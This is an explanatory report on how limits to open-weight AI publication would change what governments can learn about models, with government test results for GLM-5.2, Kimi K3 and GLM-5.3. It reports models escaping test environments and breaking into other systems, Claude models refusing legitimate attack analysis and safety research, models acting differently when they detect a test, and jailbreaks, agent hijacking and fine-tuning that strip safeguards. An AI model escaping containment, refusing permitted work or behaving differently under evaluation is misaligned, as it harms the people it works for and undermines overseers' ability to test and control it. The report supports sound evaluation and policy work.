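# Effects of restricting open-weight model distribution on government visibility into AI systems

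## What are open-weight models, and what can a government know about an AI system?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai have published such models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Governments have considered limiting the publication of weights because of the risk of misuse. One objection is that limits would leave officials knowing less about advanced AI. How much less depends on what officials can learn from a downloaded model.

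A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Training adjusts the weights so that the program gets better at predicting text. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, combines those with the weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Models differ mostly in their weights, so CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, classifies a model as open or not by whether its weights are available. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it on their own data without paying for the original training. The US Commerce Department uses the same criterion. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available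 Model Weights Report* (2024), from its telecommunications agency, NTIA, covers models whose weights the public can download "from the Internet or through other mechanisms".

People often call open-weight models "open source", often wrongly. Software has to meet ten criteria to count as open source, and CSET notes that the licences on some open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2, depart from them. For governments, the distinction between the weights and everything that went into producing them matters more. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data, the training code and any account of how the work went. Rebuilding a model requires nearly all of that material, while running it requires only the weights, a little code and enough hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report on a recent Z.ai model, says that the model does not use the permissive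 MIT licence and needs at least 217 gigabytes to run. That requirement rules out most home computers but should not rule out a government laboratory.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, ban an account, repair a weakness or switch the model off, because every request passes through servers it controls. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. Taking down the download page slows the spread, but a release "cannot be rolled back", according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. Z.ai delayed giving up this control over GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more hardening.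 KIberblick reported that the weights appeared on 28 August on Hugging Face, whose website is the main public library of AI models.

The permanence of open-weight releases worries security officials, but it is also useful to them, because an agency that has downloaded a model can return to exactly the same model years later, even if the developer has since changed or withdrawn it. A new restriction can prevent future releases without undoing past ones, so officials would keep the models they can already study, but those models would slowly go out of date.

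### Five kinds of knowledge

Government visibility means what officials can find out and check for themselves. It covers at least five things: what a model can do, how it works inside, how its developer made it, who uses it and for what, and what developers have but have not released. Published weights help much more with some of these than with others.

Open weights are most useful for finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack. The main American body that tests for this is CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until late 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older acronym is still more familiar. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model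 on their own cloud servers, without ever querying Z.ai's service. They needed nobody's permission, and Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version for the test. CAISI notes that tests of the service Z.ai sells might give different results, especially on safeguards. Customers of that service use the model together with whatever the company has added around it.

Knowing how a model works inside means knowing the computation that produces its answers. This knowledge is useful for studying evaluation awareness, in which a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently because of them. A reader can catch this if the model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but otherwise the evidence may exist only in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys several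 open-weight models, finds almost no written signs of awareness in most of them, and studies awareness that the models do not put into words by reading their activations and by altering them (steering). Joseph Bloom's team at UK AISI has also used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model. Both experiments require direct access to a model's activations, which a chat window does not provide.

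The weights file reveals little about how the developer made the model. It records the model's size and design, but not the training texts, the filters the developer applied or any unfavorable test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even auditors who are allowed to see the weights, training procedure and source code typically do not get the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites two investigations of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked. The investigators could find it because they had the datasets, whereas the weights alone would have given them, at most, grounds for suspicion.

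Published weights reveal almost nothing about who uses a model or for what, and publishing them makes this harder to find out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports on the company's behalf that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Nobody can compile the same figure for GLM-5.3, which also has strong hacking abilities, because copies run on private machines and nobody collects records of their use. CSET observes that sites such as Hugging Face show who has posted a modified version of a model and when, but officials learn nothing there about developers who keep their versions private. The records of a closed service belong to the company, and a government sees them only if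 the company shares them or a law compels it to.

The remaining models are those that developers have built but not released, such as Mythos Preview, which the public could not use when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Published weights give only indirect and late evidence about these models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. Both analyses measure the gap between release dates, so the gap to models that companies are still testing internally must be longer, and no outsider can work it out from downloaded weights.

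### Black-box and white-box access

Evaluators' access to a model determines what they can learn about its abilities and inner workings. Casper and colleagues borrowed three terms for types of access from software testing and added a fourth, "outside-the-box", for access to material surrounding the model.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test questions; try attacks written by hand or borrowed from other models |
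| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each next word | Estimate more exactly how often a behaviour occurs; steer attacks by the probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and freedom to retrain | Compute attacks; study internal mechanisms; bring out hidden abilities by retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Check data and methods; aim new tests at what the developer missed |

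Black-box testing is limited because a model has so many possible inputs that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of them. Finding a harmful answer proves that the model can give one, but finding none proves little, since an untried prompt might have produced one. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) can remain undetected through thousands of ordinary questions.

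White-box access lets testers use gradients to search for failures. A gradient measures how much a chosen result would shift if some number inside the model changed slightly, so a program can follow it towards a failure, while a black-box tester has to guess. This is harder with text, because words do not vary smoothly, but researchers have found ways to do it. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks known at the time against GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who had computed them on an open model and then transferred them. Officials can therefore learn something about closed models by studying open ones.

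Examining a model's internals can also supply evidence that a fault is absent, which questioning alone cannot do. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or flattering a user's opinions. An evaluator with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with access to the model's activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can hardly tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

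Evaluators can also retrain, or fine-tune, a model to find out what it can do when it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but a small number of new training examples can undo most of that training. UK AISI considers this test a crucial step before any open-weight release because some of the people who download the model will fine-tune it in the same way.

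Researchers define these levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues place it close to white-box access. Black-box access also varies a good deal, and evaluators can get forms of it that ordinary customers cannot. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview and two other closed American models, it used the American models through their developers' services, but with the outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

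Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access with no time limit, but a developer can also grant white-box access to a few people without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Auditors could run any analysis they like through a connection that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or they could work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They compare the second arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. These arrangements are still mostly proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to the internals of leading closed models as highly limited and says that outside testers, who often have only black-box access, depend on the developer's discretion. Testers also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude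 Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Openness, access and disclosure

People arguing about restriction often conflate three different arrangements. Public openness is a developer's decision to let everyone have the weights. Confidential access lets a government body examine a model that others may not see. A legal duty to disclose requires a developer to hand over particular information.

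Confidential access can show a government things that open weights cannot, such as how a model behaves before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports that a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in tests. But this access depends on the developer's consent. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that UK AISI has no power to force disclosure or block a release. If a company declines to let UK AISI test a model before release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public.

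A government that imposes a duty to disclose does not need the developer's consent, but it often receives only documents. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain large models to share their test results with the federal government, which gave officials the company's findings but no means of repeating the tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Europe, the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, now has the leading role. Disclosure duties need not depend on whether a model's weights are open. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. In the same report, it recommended that the government encourage audits and disclosures, and compel them where appropriate, for both open and closed models.

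A limit on publishing weights directly affects only a model's openness. An American company barred from publishing its model could still show it to CAISI in confidence, and Congress could require it to. Access to Z.ai's models would be harder to get, because the company has little reason to sign an agreement with Washington and American law has limited power over a developer in Beijing. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights.

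## Why do people say that restricting open weights would leave governments less informed?

Opponents of restricting open weights fear losing work like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. They argue that restriction would remove models that officials can inspect, shrink the outside research that officials rely on, and push talent and new releases towards countries with looser rules. Regulators at home, they say, would then see less of the technology and have less leverage over the people who make it. Each of these claims depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

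| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Officials lose models they can inspect | The rule covers models officials would really examine, binds the officials too, and leaves them no other way in |
| Outside research shrinks | Researchers need the weights of new models, cannot get them under a restricted scheme, and produce work that reaches officials |
| Talent and releases move abroad | Developers would rather move than keep their weights private at home, and other countries go on allowing publication |
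| Officials lose sight and leverage | What officials know and can influence depends mainly on where the developer is based |

People also use "restriction" for two different policies. In 2024 the American debate was mostly about whether to limit what American developers publish, which would leave fewer models for anyone to download. By 2026 it had turned to whether to limit Americans' use of models that Chinese companies publish, which would leave those models online for the rest of the world.

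### The Commerce Department's study of 2024

The main early official statement of the argument is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden requested in his October 2023 executive order. NTIA compared three options for the government: restrict the availability of weights, keep evaluating models and build the capacity to respond to dangerous ones, or accept or even promote openness. Restriction might mean a ban on publication, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, or a compulsory staged release, in which access widens as evidence about the risks comes in.

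NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter says that restrictions on publishing weights "would impede transparency into advanced AI models" and could slow research on safety and on how models work internally. The restrictions also "could force investment and talent to relocate to more permissive jurisdictions", and could leave the United States and its allies with less control over who gets particular weights. NTIA adds that the size of these effects would depend on the type of restriction, and that narrow rules might do less harm than broad ones.

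The support for these claims is thin. NTIA based its sentence on transparency on a comment from the National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, which wrote that available weights allow independent examination of a model. In the same footnote, NTIA quoted CSET's view that more research is needed on how much different degrees of access help people scrutinise a model. NTIA gave no source or figures for its warning about relocation. The study drew on a public consultation that received 332 comments, along with meetings and two public events, and NTIA described its findings as "based in large part on this feedback". NTIA did not measure how much officials had learned from open models or how much they would lose without them.

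NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and not to restrict them for now. In its *Recommendations* chapter, it argued that a ban would cut off the evidence officials needed to decide whether a ban was justified. But much of the evidence NTIA wanted would come from closed models. It treated the abilities of the best closed models as an early sign of what open models would soon be able to do, and told the government to track the delay between the two, which it called the "policymaking runway", so its advice on compulsory audits covered closed models too. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Publishing more weights does not add that capacity, because someone still has to run the tests.

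Opponents of restriction can cite the NTIA report for the claim about transparency, but NTIA did not recommend leaving open models alone either. It warned that a hands-off policy would "constrain the ability of the U.S. government to understand" the risks as they developed.

### The argument returns in 2026

In July 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese open-weight models, including trade block-lists, security warnings and perhaps an executive order. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind a widely cited definition of open-source AI, responded in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It pointed out that American security researchers and government evaluators can examine published weights, and argued that restrictions "make them opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else".

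This version of the argument does not depend on developers relocating, because they are already abroad, but it does depend on the rule applying to evaluators. A security warning would not stop anyone from examining a model, and a ban on commercial use could include an exemption that lets CAISI and university laboratories keep downloading models. The Open Source Initiative's objection applies fully only to a ban without such an exemption.

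On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appears on Microsoft's website. The signatories argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open ones let a broad community of researchers find and fix weaknesses. They warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wrote about researchers, customers and competitors but hardly at all about what a government would know, and they offered no data on research or relocation.

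Most of the leading signatories had money at stake. Lü (2026) describes their interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight AI over five years. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computers on which customers run other companies' models. Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group these two firms set up in 2025, also signed.

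The companies that did not sign the letter at first had interests too. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the firms with most to gain from a crackdown. Lü interpreted OpenAI's absence as a defence of its paid services before a stock market listing, but OpenAI signed after the launch, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The list has since grown to about 270 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The signatories may still be right about research, but the companies' interests are a reason to want better evidence than the signatories' word.

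Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that restriction "without governed alternatives" drives people from auditable services to private machines, foreign providers and smuggled chips. Gomes expects more of the activity to stay where auditors could see it if the government paired its restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, so the argument is only against restriction on its own.

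### The case on the other side

Releasing a model's weights lets officials study the model but makes it harder to learn how people use it. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do. It also reported a comment from OpenAI, which said it had been able to disrupt hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, partly because it controlled the servers the model ran on. NTIA itself concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. A rule that keeps a model on its developer's servers could therefore help officials learn more about misuse, as long as the developer looks for it and shares what it finds.

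Published weights may also reveal less than the comparison with open-source software suggests. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) points out that people write ordinary software in code that others can read, but nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its weights. Huxiu similarly complained that the industry letter's signatories were using the good reputation of readable code to support something that outsiders can only test. Testing is still valuable, as Withers accepts.

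A government could also restrict publication while requiring developers to give its own inspectors access. NTIA described a version of this for outsiders, in which only vetted researchers receive the weights. Access for inspectors would replace much of what officials lose when an American developer stops publishing, but it would require legal authority, skilled staff and protection for trade secrets.

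The White House's new voluntary review of advanced models leaves out open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In response, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that a company should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of its model whether or not it publishes the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw that as no reason to let it skip the checks. He wants Congress to make the review compulsory, and he would ban only the models that fail it.

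The main advantage of MacCarthy's proposed review for government visibility is that officials would examine an open model before publication. Under an exemption, they may not examine it until the day everyone else can. If the model passed the review, the public would still get the weights. Europe has already moved some way in this direction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the EU's voluntary code of practice, which advises developers of both open and closed models to put core safety measures in place before release.

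Critics often object that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. The objection matters less if the purpose of the review is to gather information, because evaluators can fine-tune the safeguards away before they test.

The ban on failed models is harder to defend. MacCarthy argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by companies like Amazon, and that American law can reach both. But in 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to shut down. NTIA used this case to show how a developer's control ends. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026)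 argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, out of the sight of ordinary companies. A ban would also make the remaining users harder for officials to see.

### Which steps hold up?

Whether officials lose models to inspect depends almost entirely on how the government writes the rule. If the rule only banned publication, they would lose access to future American models. If it also made inspection compulsory, they would keep most of that access and might see models earlier than they do now. Under a ban on Chinese models, they would lose a great deal of access if the ban applied to CAISI, but very little otherwise.

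The claim about outside research is the strongest of the four. An inspector's right to enter a company's premises does not help a university laboratory. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, told NTIA that open weights let many more people study safety than the few employed at industry laboratories. Researchers also use open models as tools. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried analysing the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The staff then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, which did help. Under a strict ban on Chinese models, they would have needed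 something else. A closed provider could lift its safeguards for trusted investigators, but it would have to arrange that before the emergency.

Nobody has shown how much less officials would know if open weights were restricted. Researchers could use older models for years to study some questions, such as how to read a model's internal computation, but they would need the new model to study others, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack.

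The claim that restrictions would drive developers abroad has the weakest support. Gomes's evidence is mostly about other kinds of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed said their organisations suspected or had evidence of employees using prohibited AI tools. Neither example involves a developer that moved abroad because it could not publish its weights.

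A developer can also respond by staying in the country and keeping its weights private. Mistral did this voluntarily with its Mistral Large model in early 2024, offering it only through online services, including Microsoft's. Withers connects the decision with the rising cost of training. One commercial decision does not show how companies would react to a legal ban, but it does show that a company can withhold a model's weights without relocating. Such a company also remains subject to subpoenas and any inspection law.

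The claim about leverage is mostly wrong if developers stay in the United States. Even if they leave, it doesn't account for the value of American customers. MacCarthy would require foreign and domestic companies to pass the safety review before selling in the United States, which gives a developer in Paris or Beijing a reason to cooperate. That pressure would be weaker on a company that gives its weights away and earns little from Americans.

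## What do government evaluators learn from published weights?

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which its staff ran on their own servers, is the most detailed public example of what a government can learn from a downloaded model. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing 22 days later, on 8 July. The results, which CAISI (2026) released on 17 July, cover hacking ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, none of which Z.ai had reported on. CAISI got all its results by giving the model questions and tasks. It published nothing about the model's internal workings, though it could have studied them using the weights.

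### The test of GLM-5.2

Anyone who runs another company's model has to make sure that a poor score doesn't come from a faulty installation. CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics, and reproduced the scores. It ran a version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers. Details like these affect results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for that subject.

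CAISI then compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
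| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100 |

The four models score about the same in science and mathematics, where they get nearly everything right, but differ widely in hacking and programming. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and close to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. On PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps secret, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had advertised a coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

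CAISI tested the security of agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by reading email and opening documents. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. CAISI built a simulated office and tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones.

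The safeguard tests produced the most useful warning. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which call for real attack code without mentioning a malicious purpose. An official who knew only about the refusals would have thought the model much safer than it was. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

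CAISI's earlier reports cover other behaviour that a developer has little reason to publicise. In September 2025 it reported on three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

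A model's political bias can depend on the language of the question, so testing only in English can miss most of it. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, other people can repeat CAISI's tests if the test questions are also public. They could not have done so if Z.ai had shared the weights confidentially with CAISI alone.

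### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: testing before and after the weights

Two releases from later in 2026 allow a rough comparison, because the developers launched the models before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it in between, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The assessment covers only a small selection of hacking tests, a limit the institutes attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

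The institutes still learned a good deal. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent the exploits or the simulated attacks.

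But the institutes published nothing on Kimi K3's resistance to hijacking, its answers to biology questions or its general ability. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models, which had also been tested on other hacking skills.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 June | 16 July | 14 August |
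| Weights | 16 June | Due by 27 July | 28 August |
| Government report | 17 July | 23 July | 17 September |
| Days from launch to report | 31 | 7 | 34 |
| Subjects | General ability, hacking, agent security, safeguards | Hacking | Hacking |

Officials may need the weights for a full test, possibly because a secret test loses much of its value once a developer has seen the questions. However, UK AISI and CAISI did not explain what the problem with Kimi K3's hosting was, and they may have chosen a few hacking tests because they wanted an answer within days. The comparison would be much stronger if the same testers had run the same tests on Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out.

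UK AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were available. NIST's list of publications from its centre includes no fuller assessment of the model, and the centre's next assessment of a Chinese model was on GLM-5.3. Published weights allow fuller testing, but evaluators have limited staff and computers, which they also need for testing newer models. Kimi K3 is also very large. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a tester needs a cluster of specialised chips to run the model.

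Irregular, a private security firm, tested a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had solved none. Neither model completed a verified attack in Irregular's hardest set, which uses real software. Irregular therefore ranked the two models in the same order as the institutes had in July. Officials got the ranking right without a full test, although they learned less about each model.

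Until the weights appeared, outsiders relied mainly on Z.ai's own claims about GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai's published results included a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The reporters Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's figure for ExploitBench as 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

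CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability 20 days after the weights came out. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano's team also tested the model's safeguards, and simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone with the weights can check this result. Irregular's researchers report in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, their best result for an open model. They also found that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

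Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the state-backed technology agency IPA, came close to seriously underestimating GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in the institute's first run the model scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below its predecessor. Staff found from the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades its work. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34. It fully succeeded in seven tasks, where its attack code could run anything the tester chose.

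Japan's results also make it possible to compare scores from several testers, here converted to percentages:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | No result reported | 54.4 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | About 61 (best of three attempts) |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24 | Not in their report |
| Japan's institute, first run | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | 21.0 | 52.1 |

The corrected Japanese score for GLM-5.2 is within half a point of CAISI's. For GLM-5.3, the Japanese score is close to Z.ai's own, and CAISI's score is higher at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts. So Z.ai's claim about its model's hacking ability was roughly right. There is no sign in the scores that two weeks of hardening made the public version much worse at writing attacks.

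An error in the test software caused the low first score, and the staff noticed only because the result looked implausible. A similar error could go unnoticed in any test that finds little ability. The Japanese institute cautions that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove that an open model lacks it, since users can change the tools and instructions as they like. Testing errors are easier to trace in a downloaded copy, which does not change between runs.

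### How far behind are open models?

Officials also use these tests to estimate how soon the abilities of the best closed models will be available for download. Estimates range from about four to eight months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Two months later, CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implied a gap of about six months in general ability, and its comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implied a gap of about four months in hacking. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

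| Source | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

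UK AISI reached its range of four to seven months in two ways. It gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. For GLM-5.2 this was Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also ran the models through simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It says its method probably underestimates open models a little, because its staff didn't tune their set-up to each one.

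CAISI combines many tests into a single score, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are therefore e^(θ − δ). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. To find the lag, CAISI looks for when American models had the same score as DeepSeek's.

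The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. GLM-5.2 almost matches the American models in mathematics but scores about half as high as the best of them on PortBench, so its overall score depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes and how it weights them. The choice of tests may partly explain the change from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests with results for both in CAISI's July report. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, by seven points. But the May evaluation also included a test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek's model scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%, and CAISI lists no such test among those it used in July.

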